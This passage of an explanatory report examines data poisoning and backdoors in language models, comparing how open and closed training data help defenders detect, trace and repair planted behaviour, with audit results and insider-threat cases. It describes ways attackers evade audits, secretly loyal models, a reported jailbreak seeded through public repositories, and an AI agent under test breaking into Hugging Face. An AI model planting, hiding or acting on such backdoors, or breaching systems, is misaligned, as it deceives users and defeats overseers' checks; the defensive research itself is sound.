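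Kaneko then proves something more encouraging about backdoors that an attacker plants through poisoned data alone. Let V(x) be 1 if an input x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker trains a model on m examples labelled in this way. Let h(x) be 1 if the finished model's backdoor fires on x. If the backdoor fails on at most a share ε₁ of triggered inputs, and fires by mistake on at most a share ε₀ of the others, then

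Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁).

A backdoor that works also accurately detects its own trigger, and the attacker made it from m labelled examples. A defender with m labelled examples can run the same training and get an equally good detector.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of numbers, the attacker's models distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones 86% to 94% of the time, and the defender's did so 85% to 93% of the time. When the trigger followed a rule from a family that is very hard to learn, both sides stayed at about 50%, no better than chance. The rule was too hard for the attacker to plant as well as for the defender to recover.

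However, the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and finding them is usually the hard part. The proof also does not cover training text that an attacker has optimised to match a secret, so it seems not to apply to the method in *Winter Soldier*.

### Auditing the trained model

If the records show no sign of poison, defenders can test the model instead, most simply by asking it questions. Draganov and colleagues asked their pro-Reagan models four questions, such as "Who or what is your loyalty towards?", and had GPT-5 judge whether anything in the answers seemed abnormal.

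*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft built to reconstruct triggers. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned data they were trained on. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it generate text from there, under 510 different settings. It collects the strings that keep recurring and tries each one in front of ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the question, make its output much more predictable and change what it writes. The scanner ranks the strings by these signs, then checks whether any of the top ten changes the model's answers.

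*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) looks for poison with no trigger, which takes effect whenever the model does a certain kind of task. The Northgate records would be an example if they lacked the odd phrase, since they would take effect on any request for banking advice. The method compares a tuned model with its base model on 141 kinds of task and picks the three on which their predictions differ most. It then samples answers from both models and looks for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the tuned model's answers and in none of the base model's.

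| Audit | What the auditor needs | Poisoned models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions (Draganov and colleagues) | Permission to query the model | All tests of pro-Reagan models with no trigger | 30% of tests |
| Trigger reconstruction (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | The model's weights | 36 of 41 with a fixed reply, 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code | 0 of 13 |
| Localize-and-Detect (Sun and colleagues) | Answers and token probabilities from the tuned and base models, and a list of likely tasks | 56 of 108 Llama models, including 45 of the 53 in which the attack worked well | 1 of 30 |

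None of these audits requires the training data. Their results are good enough to be useful, but each has large gaps.

Direct questioning raises too many false alarms to show on its own whether a model is poisoned. If one model in twenty carried this kind of poison, only about 15% of the alarms would be real. Direct questioning also did badly on the Reagan-to-Catholicism backdoor. The judge flagged something suspicious in 80% of tests on one student model and in 20% or fewer on the other three, and it never identified a backdoor. Petri, a program in which one language model questions another, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones in either version of the attack.

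Microsoft's scanner suits backdoors in which a fixed trigger phrase produces a fixed reply. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. A trigger defined by meaning is much harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 passages that the model wrote unprompted had anything to do with the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers of this kind when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy examples but failed in more realistic settings. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

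Sun and colleagues also ran Microsoft's scanner on 18 of their task-poisoned models. It flagged none of them, because there was no trigger to find. But the text it extracted from each model contained fragments of the planted content, so a person reading that text might have noticed something the automatic score missed.

Their own method fails if the auditor doesn't think of the right task. When they took the poisoned task off the list, the method passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. An attacker can also avoid detection by rotating between several names for the same thing, so none reaches 60%. The method would probably work poorly against *Phantom Transfer* too, because a general fondness for Reagan doesn't have to produce any repeated phrase in ordinary answers, though nobody appears to have tested this.

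### Whether the training data makes an audit better

Some results from Microsoft's team and from Sun and colleagues show where training data would help an audit, though neither group compared the same audit with and without the data.

The clearest case is the list of tasks, which someone with the instruction dataset could compile without leaving out the poisoned one. When Sun and colleagues specified the poisoned task, their method caught 64 of the 108 models instead of 56. Readers of the dataset wouldn't know which task was poisoned, so they could expect to catch at most 64 at the same settings. The gain could be larger for a dataset with many tasks. When the team trained on 40 or 100 ordinary tasks instead of 20, the method found the poisoned task in at most 2 of 12 models, down from 8. Checking the top ten tasks instead of three brought the number back to 8 but took over three times as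 much computation.

The data would also help with false alarms. The method flagged one clean model because "make sure" kept appearing in its summaries of conversations. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't tell such habits from poison without knowing what the model trained on. An auditor with the data could search for the phrase and see where it came from.

Published data would similarly help with trigger reconstruction. If the scanner returned "under a copper moon" as a possible trigger, an auditor could search the corpus for the poisoned records. Those records might then serve as the labelled examples that Kaneko's defender needs. Testing the model also helps auditors who have the data, since Egler and colleagues' auditing model caught more than twice as many attacks when it could test the model being audited as well as read the data.

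The scanner also partly makes up for missing data. It gets a model to output poisoned training examples it has memorized, so anyone with the weights can recover some of what the developer never published. This helps outsiders check models with public weights but closed data, such as Qwen 3, but not models they can reach only through a company's website.

### Whether this hurts open data more than closed data

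Poison like this defeats the simplest form of the many-eyes argument, that a reader will notice a bad record and report it. A closed developer's staff would miss the poison too, because they would be reading the same harmless-looking answers. The attack in *Phantom Transfer* also doesn't require the victim's data to be public. The attacker writes a new dataset and only has to persuade someone to train on it.

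Open datasets may still be more exposed to this attack if strangers wrote them, but that added risk comes from who can write the data. Publishing a dataset from a trusted supplier wouldn't make the attack any easier.

Openness keeps one advantage even when readers can't see the poison, because anyone can train a small model on a public instruction dataset and then question that model. Draganov and colleagues did this well over a hundred times with datasets of roughly Alpaca's size, so a research group can afford it. Outsiders could compare that model with one trained on a different teacher model's answers to the same prompts, and look for attitudes that appear in only one of them. They would need to repeat the test because it gives false alarms, and they would probably miss poison that takes effect only when a trigger is present. With closed data, only the developer can run this test. Everyone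 else has to wait for the finished model, in which the dataset's effect is mixed with those of all the others.

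## Check whether a flaw can be traced and repaired

Suppose customers complain that a chatbot keeps recommending the invented Northgate Bank. Its developer has to find the training records that caused this, remove the behaviour from the model and convince users that it is gone. The dataset's publisher has to correct the data and warn everyone else who trained on it. Open data makes it much easier to find the records, but helps much less with reaching people who already have copies.

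### Matching an answer to training text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes an Ai2 tool that lets users check whether parts of a model's answer appear word for word in its training data. The tool searches the data from every stage of training. For the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, that is 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

The tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that also appear in the data. It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest product, which tend to be long or unusual. For an answer of 460 tokens, it keeps 23. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how much they have in common with the whole conversation. This takes about 4.5 seconds on average, because Ai2 has sorted the text in advance.

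If the chatbot's advice repeated a sentence from the poisoned Northgate records, a user could find those records with the tool. But the tool searches for text from the model's answer and ignores the user's prompt, so it wouldn't highlight a trigger unless the model repeated it.

Small changes in wording also make the tool less reliable. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, the tool scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. The tool would also fail on the secrets that Bouaziz and colleagues taught their models, since those never appeared in the training text.

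Liu and colleagues warn that even an exact match doesn't show that a document caused the answer. Thousands of harmless pages may contain the same phrase about student savings accounts.

### Finding the records that taught a behaviour

Researchers can test for a cause by removing the suspected records, retraining the model and seeing whether the behaviour goes away. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, did this in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* for a fault that nobody had planted in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. After preference training, the model complied with some harmful requests that it had refused before, as long as the request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

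The team took 150 requests of this kind and recorded the model's internal activity for the new, compliant answer and for the old refusal. They subtracted one from the other and averaged the results, which gave a list of numbers, b, representing the change in behaviour. For each preference pair i, they subtracted the activity for the rejected answer from the activity for the preferred one, which gave dᵢ. They scored each pair by

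b · dᵢ / (|b| |dᵢ|).

The score is positive when a pair pushes the model towards the fault and negative when it pushes the other way. Many of the highest-scoring pairs looked mislabelled, with a harmful answer marked as better than a refusal. The team then changed the data and repeated the preference training.

| Change to the 378,000 preference pairs | Reduction in harmful answers | Effect on other abilities |
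|---|---|---|
| Delete the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% | No loss in maths, instruction following or a test of excessive refusal |
| Swap the marks on those pairs | 78% | Small loss in maths |
| Drop the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% | No loss in maths |

Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a method based on gradients (how each record would change the model's weights) and $500 for a language-model judge. *Concept Influence* (2026) found that simple methods of this kind performed about as well as the standard gradient-based approach and ran more than ten times as fast.

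But deleting 30,000 pairs removes 8% of the dataset without establishing which of those pairs did the damage. When Goodfire deleted the smallest number of pairs it tried, the two methods that need more compute worked better.

In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 records of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, so they knew exactly which records were bad. A model trained on the mixture gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. They then used several methods to pick 6,000 records to delete, and retrained the model.

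| How they chose the 6,000 records | Bad records deleted | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Gradients | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Change in internal activity during training | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Classifier trained on internal activity | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The judge missed only 163 bad records and deleted 163 harmless ones. False alarms matter much less when deleting records than when deciding whether to accuse a contributor. If the judge wrongly flagged the same 2.7% of the 2.25 million instruction examples for Olmo 3, the developer would lose about 61,000 good records, which it could probably do without.

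The judge succeeded because anyone could see that the advice was bad. Judges did far worse on the harmless-looking answers in *Phantom Transfer*.

Rosser and Lee had much less success with ordinary habits that a model shows after instruction tuning. Only about 0.2% of their training records contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", but deleting the 10% of records that seemed most responsible did not make the model say this less often. Across seven habits, deleting the suspected records generally worked no better than deleting random ones, except for refusals. The team suspects that the model had learned most of these habits earlier, and that almost any instruction data would bring them out. They trained on only a 1% sample, with a form of tuning that takes little compute, so a full run might behave differently. Still, a developer could clean its instruction data thoroughly and then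 find that the behaviour came from the pretraining corpus.

Tracing a flaw is easier when a model looks up documents while answering, because the investigator can start from the documents it retrieved for the bad answer. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports identifying poisoned documents in the databases these models search with more than 97% accuracy. With training data, the investigator has no short list to start from, because every record contributed to the weights.

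### What outsiders can do only with open data

Goodfire could make its repair because Ai2 had published the preference pairs and the version of the model from just before preference training. With only the finished weights, outsiders could have shown that the model complied with harmful requests, but they couldn't have scored the pairs, corrected them and retrained the model.

Goodfire later looked for problems without deciding in advance what they would be. Its *predictive data debugging* examined Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train Olmo 3, and found that the data also weakened some refusals. Ai2 (2026) reports that the same work found preference training had made the model more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Developers would be unlikely to think of testing for that, and a planted preference for one bank could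 be just as hard to anticipate.

A closed developer can do all of this with its own data. Liu and colleagues note that their tool works for any model whose provider holds the full training data, so a company could offer it to customers without releasing the dataset. But customers would depend on the company to run the search honestly and act on the results.

### Withdrawing a dataset

LAION withdrew LAION-5B on 19 December 2023, after Thiel used fingerprints of known illegal images to show that some of its links led to child sexual abuse material. LAION complains that it learned of the findings from the press only a day before the report came out, although the researchers had known for weeks or months. Public inspection works better when people who find flaws warn the publisher early, as Truffle Security did when it told Hugging Face about exposed credentials.

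The repair took just over eight months. LAION had already computed hashes of the images to guard against poisoning, so it could check for illegal material without opening any links. It compared these hashes with about 16 million hashes of known or suspected illegal material from two child-protection organisations, and with more from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel had confirmed, and released the result as Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024. Many of the other removed links were probably dead by then.

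Anyone with an old copy could clean it by deleting the entries missing from the new version. A list of just the 2,236 links would have been a directory of child abuse images. But LAION had also removed about 65 million other entries that its filters marked as suspicious, so only about one in 29,000 of the missing links was among the 2,236.

Deleting the original did not remove the copies people had already made. When LAION released the new version, it was still urging laboratories to stop using the old one. Models trained on the old data also stayed in use. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that an older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion remained easily accessible until that week, when the company Runway ML removed it. Stanford had identified that version as the most popular model for making explicit images.

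Text datasets spread in the same way. Correcting LMSYS-Chat-1M would not have removed the exposed Amazon key from its copies.

### Reaching people who have the bad version

A host or publisher can contact only the people it can identify. Anyone could download the original LAION-5B list, so LAION posted a notice on its website asking users to delete it or remove the suspect links. People who want Re-LAION-5B must request access through Hugging Face and state their affiliation. LAION could in principle contact them about a future problem, but not anyone they shared the data with.

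Hosts therefore can't reliably notify everyone who downloaded a bad version, and they can't recall the files. A publisher could require registration for every dataset, but this would discourage some casual readers who might find flaws.

If a publisher hid a different secret of the kind Bouaziz and colleagues designed in each version of its dataset, it might also be able to tell from the finished models which ones had been trained on the flawed version. It would have to add the secrets before release, though, and they would be a mild form of poison in its own data.

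### Why a planted behaviour can survive repair

Training a model a little more is the quickest way to repair it, but ordinary fine-tuning mostly changes how the model handles inputs like those in the new data. If that data doesn't contain a backdoor's trigger, the training doesn't correct the model's response to it. This probably explains why the file-path backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted survived three stages of clean training.

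Unlearning methods start from the bad records and try to make the model behave as if it had never seen them. The evidence on whether this removes poison is mixed. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which the leading methods failed to remove it. *DUP* (2025) reports success with language models, using a detector to pick out suspicious records and training the model to forget them. *MUBox* (2025) compared methods on image models and found that results varied greatly with the type of attack and the setting. Its tests also assumed that the developer had already identified the poisoned data, which is often the hardest part.

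A developer that knows about only some of the poison can't rely on retraining either. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any poison left in the data will teach the new model the same trigger. Suppose an attacker planted 500 documents for the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues studied, and readers found 240 of them. The remaining 260 would probably be enough to recreate the backdoor, since 250 worked in the original experiments. A search that found 97% would leave 15, well below the 100 that failed in those experiments.

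### What retraining costs

The compute needed for a repair depends mainly on which training stage the bad data entered. All the instruction, preference and reinforcement data for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 came to 1.6 billion tokens, about one for every 2,900 in the full training set. A developer who saved a copy of the model from just before those stages can repeat them with fairly little compute.

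Pretraining costs far more. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly 48 Nvidia H100 chips could train a 1.61-billion-parameter model with ordinary software. At that speed, training on 400 billion tokens would take about four days and cost about $12,000 at $2.50 per chip per hour, the price Goodfire used.

If the cost rises in proportion to both parameters and tokens, one pass through the OLMo 2 data with a 32-billion-parameter model would cost

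$12,000 × (32 / 1.61) × (4,600 / 400) ≈ $2.7 million.

That figure leaves out staff, failed runs and the later training stages. A well-funded company could pay it once, but not every time someone reported a few bad documents.

Saved intermediate versions of a model offer limited help with repairs. A developer who knows the order of the data can restart from just before the first poisoned document. But if an attacker's 250 documents are scattered at random, the first will appear on average after only 0.4% of the training run, so the developer has to repeat nearly all of it.

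### Showing which data produced the model

After cleaning its data and retraining, a developer still has to show that the new model came from the clean version. It can start by publishing a hash of the whole dataset before training, which commits it to that version. Zingg and colleagues suggest recording the hash on a public ledger that also establishes the date. Anyone with the dataset can then check it against the hash, however large the dataset is. But the hash doesn't connect the data to the model, so a dishonest developer could commit to one dataset and train on another.

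Retraining alone wouldn't settle the matter, because computers round their results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and different chips use different orders. Two training runs on identical data can therefore end with slightly different weights, even when both are done honestly.

Donaghy and colleagues removed these differences. They fixed the order of every sum and used one published number to set the order of the data. They also published a hash for each of the 80,957 training steps. An auditor can replay a step with the declared data, even on a different kind of chip, and check that the result matches exactly. Replaying the whole run would take a single H100 more than three and a half years, so they plan for many auditors to check different steps.

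How well this works depends on how a cheating developer spreads the undisclosed data. Suppose it used such data in k steps and auditors replayed n steps chosen at random. The chance of catching it would be about

1 − (1 − k/80,957)ⁿ.

If the developer spread 250 documents over 250 steps, auditors would need to replay about 970 steps for a 95% chance of including at least one that contains a document. That would take roughly two weeks on one H100. But 250 documents of 1,680 tokens would fit easily into a single step of 4.7 million tokens. If the developer put them all in one step, auditors would have to replay about 95% of the run for the same chance.

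Donaghy and colleagues estimate that the extra certainty required about five times the resources of ordinary training. Their own figures imply nearly seven times once the hashing after every step is included. They could train on only a tenth as many tokens as Ai2 used for a similar OLMo 2 model, and their model averaged 25.4 on a set of tests, compared with 31.9 for Ai2's. This kind of audit can expose undisclosed data, but poison in the declared data would pass every check.

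In attested training, users trust a chip maker and the security of its hardware instead of replaying the training. The developer runs the training inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that the computer's operator can't alter. The hardware measures the training code, and the code adds hashes of the data it used and the weights it produced. The hardware then signs this report with a key that the manufacturer has certified. Users can compare the signed report with the published files, as Zingg and colleagues explain.

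The main obstacle has been scale. Most widely available protected environments run on ordinary processors, which are too slow for training large models, according to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026). Newer hardware may change this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that extends the protection to several graphics chips and encrypts the connections between them.

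| Method | Largest model covered so far | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | Any size, since it covers only the data | That the developer trained on that data |
| Verifiable training (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.61 billion parameters, pretrained on 400 billion tokens | That auditors replay enough steps |
| Attested training (Zingg and colleagues) | Small models, and fine-tuning of existing ones | The chip maker and its hardware |

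### Why public checks need open data

An auditor can't replay a training step without the records used in it. Attested training can run on closed data, but the public then receives only a hash of the dataset and can't tell from it whether the records contain poison. Zingg and colleagues therefore argue that attested training gives the public a full guarantee only when the data, code and weights are all open.

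Keeping training data closed is less of a problem when the person checking already has the data. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for fine-tuning closed models at full speed. The company doing the tuning records commitments to its intermediate results, then recomputes parts of the work inside a protected processor. A customer who supplied the tuning data could use the system to check that the company had trained on it as agreed, but would still learn nothing about the data used to train the original model.

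Zero-knowledge proofs could in theory go further, because they let someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes them for fine-tuning, but Zingg and colleagues judge that they require too much computation for training whole models. Even if they required less, each proof would need a precise claim. A company could prove that its hidden dataset leaves out a given list of bad records, but not that it contains no poison at all, because nobody has a test that recognises every kind.

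## Compare with keeping the data closed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the data behind their main models. Supporters of this policy argue that closed data is better protected because attackers can't study it. Critics reply that it only gets less scrutiny. Both could be right, since secrecy could reduce the amount of poisoned data that gets into a dataset while making any that does get in less likely to be found.

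Companies also have reasons to close their data that are unrelated to poisoning. Zingg and colleagues point out that anyone can search an open dataset for copyrighted text or personal information, while it is harder to prove that a closed model trained on such material. They add that legal uncertainty has already reduced the supply of open training data. A company's decision to keep its data closed is therefore weak evidence that it considers closed data safer.

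### Where closed developers get their data

Developers that keep their training data closed use much the same sources as those that open it. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's training and testing, lists public web pages, non-public data from other companies, work by paid contractors, conversations with consenting users, and data Anthropic generated itself. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 mentions the public internet, data from partners, and material from users and human trainers.

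Both cards describe the checks on this data in a few lines. Anthropic mentions removing duplicates and classifying text. OpenAI mentions filtering for quality, reducing personal information, and using classifiers to keep out harmful material such as sexual content involving children. Filters like these look for text that is obviously bad. Neither company's description of its data mentions a check for planted backdoors, though either may run one privately.

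Much of the data for the later stages of training comes from suppliers. One of the largest is Mercor, which recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help write it. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Sina's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Mercor looking for failed or acquired startups that would sell their code, internal chats, documents and email. The people who wrote those emails years ago probably weren't trying to poison training data, but now that buyers are known to want such archives, someone could prepare a poisoned one.

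Each of these sources lets somebody add to or change the training data. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that attackers mostly need inside access to poison the later stages, because most of that data is private. They make an exception for user feedback. An outsider could draw biased answers out of a chatbot and rate them highly, and the company might then train on the ratings. If the company uses one rated conversation in a thousand, an attacker would need about 100,000 conversations to get 100 poisoned examples into the training data. That is too many for one person but not for a program with many accounts. Secrecy helps defenders a little, because the attacker doesn't know what fraction of conversations the company uses.

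At least one outsider reports poisoning a closed dataset through the web. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories, DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it, and users could then bypass the model's safeguards. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. R1's training data is closed, so outsiders can't confirm this by searching it, which would take seconds with an open, indexed corpus.

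### What secrecy keeps from an attacker

| What an attacker could use | Effect of closing the data |
|---|---|
| The list of web addresses a developer collects | Hidden, though large sites are easy to guess |
| The developer's filters | Hidden, if the developer also keeps its pipeline closed |
| Confirmation that planted text got in | Mostly hidden until the model comes out, and often afterwards |
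| Subjects and languages with little coverage | Hidden in the data, but anyone can test the model for them |
| The timetable for Wikipedia's snapshots | None, because Wikipedia's process is public |
| A chance to post on the web, rate a chatbot's answers or take contract work | None |
| An employee's access to the data | None |

Closing the data makes each attempt less likely to succeed, but it doesn't stop attackers from trying again. If secrecy cuts the success rate to a tenth, an attacker can compensate by making ten times as many attempts, provided they are easy to repeat, as automated comments on web pages are. Buying lapsed domains costs money each time, so hiding the address list gives much better protection against that attack.

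The row on languages matters more for another kind of attack. Zingg and colleagues cite several studies in which harmful requests got past a model's safeguards more often in languages with little training text. An attacker could look up those languages in the data, but could also try a few languages without it, so keeping the data closed gives the developer very little protection.

All of this protection depends on the company keeping its secrets. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an intelligence agency that steals the passwords of several engineers at an AI company, works out which text gets past the company's filters, and floods public code repositories with it. The agency reads the company's files but never alters them. Kerckhoffs warned against relying on secrets that an enemy could capture.

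### Getting training data back out of a model

People can also extract some of a model's training data from the model itself. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues recovered thousands of training examples from commercial models, including ChatGPT, even though developers had trained those models to behave as helpful assistants. Zingg and colleagues conclude that it would be "naive to assume that training data can stay hidden" just because nobody published it.

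Leaks of memorised training examples are a serious problem for privacy, since even one medical record can do harm. They help a poisoner much less. Thousands of examples are a tiny part of a corpus with trillions of tokens, limited to what the model happened to memorise, and they don't include the filters or a list of sources. An attacker might learn that some planted text got in, but only after the model has finished training.

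Extraction can also help defenders, since Microsoft's trigger scanner uses it to recover poisoned examples from models with public weights.

### Breaches at suppliers and hosts

In March 2026 a hacking group planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI services. The code collected passwords and access keys. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that the malicious versions were online for only about 40 minutes. They still reached Mercor, which told Nolan it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

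Mercor has confirmed the breach but not what the thieves took. Nolan described the exposure of customers' datasets as unconfirmed. The Next Web, citing court filings and the hackers' own claims, put the total at about four terabytes: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. A dataset could still have been stolen even though those items account for the whole amount, because a million instruction records of four kilobytes each would take up only four gigabytes, a thousandth of the total.

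The Next Web reported that the breach may also have exposed how Mercor's customers select data, tell contractors to label it, and plan their training. This could help a poisoner more than the records would. Someone who knows what reviewers look for can write poisoned data that passes review, whereas a finished set of records is mostly useful for practice.

Meta paused its work with Mercor, and OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that Mercor had lost its work for Meta because of the breach, but was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion. Customers can evidently punish a supplier for poor security, though in this case the breach didn't seem to deter investors much.

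These reports describe theft, and none mentions altered training records, but that is only mildly reassuring. Lapsus$, the gang that said it stole the Mercor data, published samples because it wanted to sell the rest, but someone who had used stolen passwords to change a few hundred records would have kept quiet.

Hosts can also leak private data. In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and that there was no evidence of tampering with public ones. The company later said, in a timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), that the intruder had accessed five customer datasets and that no others were affected.

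If an intruder alters a popular public dataset, people with older copies can compare them with the new version and find the changes. With a private dataset, only the owner can check for changes, and only if it kept a clean copy or a hash somewhere the intruder couldn't reach.

### What an insider can do

Employees who work on a closed dataset can still see it. Banerjee and Aarne note that an employee can study the company's filters and write poisoned data that gets past them, an advantage outsiders lose when the dataset is closed. They also think companies probably check tuning data less carefully than web text because the companies expect attacks to come from the web. They give no measurements, and outsiders can't make their own.

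Senior people are a particular problem because an executive can often override security controls and give a plausible business reason for unusual access. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that companies check and limit everyone's access to the training process, including executives' access. It also warns that an insider could split an attack between pretraining and later stages so that each part looks harmless by itself. If a company has separate teams for each stage, nobody might see both parts.

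The insider could also target the tools meant to catch the attack. The agenda cites a 2026 study by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, a separate model that screens requests and answers. These classifiers have their own training data, which a developer might keep closed even if it opened its main training data. Outside readers would then miss this attack.

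The insider could also be an AI system. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) lists a misaligned AI system, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, among the possible attackers. AI systems that help write or select training data have write access to it, and keeping the data secret from the public doesn't limit that access.

### Models that secretly serve someone

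*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without the knowledge of its operators, auditors or users. That actor, which the paper calls the principal, could be a foreign government or an executive at the company that made the model. Outside scrutiny matters most when the principal is an executive, because the people who check the data may work for that executive.

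Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models of this kind to find out who could detect them. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 60,000 invented conversations. In test conversations where the user held extreme views that would benefit one particular politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them about 70% of the time. It did so at most 2.5% of the time when the user lacked such views or the views favoured a different politician.

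The researchers then looked for the loyalty by talking to the models, as customers of a closed company would have to. They tried five methods, including asking directly and starting the model's answer for it. When the auditor didn't know the politician's name, no method ever worked, even if the auditor knew what kind of user triggered the loyalty. With the name, the highest success rate for any method on any model was 17%. An auditor could work through a list of possible principals, but testing 50 names with 50 possible triggers, at 20 conversations per combination, would take 50,000 conversations.

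Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned data with ordinary conversations and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate 100 random records from each mixture for how concerning they were.

| Share of records poisoned | Poisoned records expected in the sample | Records given the top rating | Of those, actually poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
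| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The checker missed more than half of the poison, and the samples were very small. But one confirmed record is enough to start an investigation. It would probably also reveal the politician's name, which the auditors needed but couldn't get from the model.

This poison was easy to recognise because it openly encouraged extreme acts. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that a checker might miss subtler poison, like that in *Phantom Transfer*. A sample of 100 records is also too small to reliably catch rarer poison. If one record in a thousand were poisoned, the sample would have about a 10% chance of including a poisoned record.

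However, a loyalty like this seems to require many poisoned records. In the same study, a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed reply worked every time after fewer than 900 records, while the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000. A volunteer could hardly slip in that many, but the developer or an insider with control of a dataset could.

A company can run this check on its own data to catch a dishonest employee. If the company itself is dishonest, an outsider has to run it, which requires open data. The company could still publish different data from what it used, but that takes more work than publishing nothing.

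In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. According to the research agenda, xAI said that this was unintended and came from what the model knew about its own origins. That may well be true, but xAI hasn't published Grok 4's training data, so nobody outside the company can look for records that would support or contradict the explanation.

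### How much companies disclose

Stanford and several other universities score AI companies on how much they reveal. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated 13 companies on 100 questions. The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. New questions and a different set of companies may explain some of the fall, but Meta, which the index had scored every year, lost 29 points and OpenAI lost 14.

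Twenty of the questions concern training data, such as the main sources of each type of data, the dataset's size and whether outsiders can access it. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies tend to score poorly on disclosing how they acquire data and what it contains, and that they were also opaque about data in the two earlier editions. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes the whole industry as "systemically opaque" about training data.

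Publishing a model's weights doesn't make a company open about its data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which all publish weights, averaged 30 across all 100 questions. IBM scored 95, while Midjourney and xAI each scored 14, so companies in the same business evidently have a lot of choice about what to reveal. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. When a corpus is open, outsiders can check that overlap themselves.

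These scores support the claim that closed data gets less outside scrutiny. They don't measure how well companies check their data in private. A company can also earn most of the points by describing its data without releasing any, so a high score wouldn't mean that outsiders had looked for poison.

### What disclosure laws require

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Companies have to give the size of the data in broad ranges, name the large public datasets they used, and say whether they used licensed data, user data or text from other models. They also have to list the top 10% of web domains they collected data from, ranked by amount of content, although small companies can list fewer, and describe how they removed illegal content.

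California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary must cover where the data came from or who owns it, roughly how many data points there are, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether it includes personal information. The developer must also say whether it cleaned the data and whether it used synthetic data.

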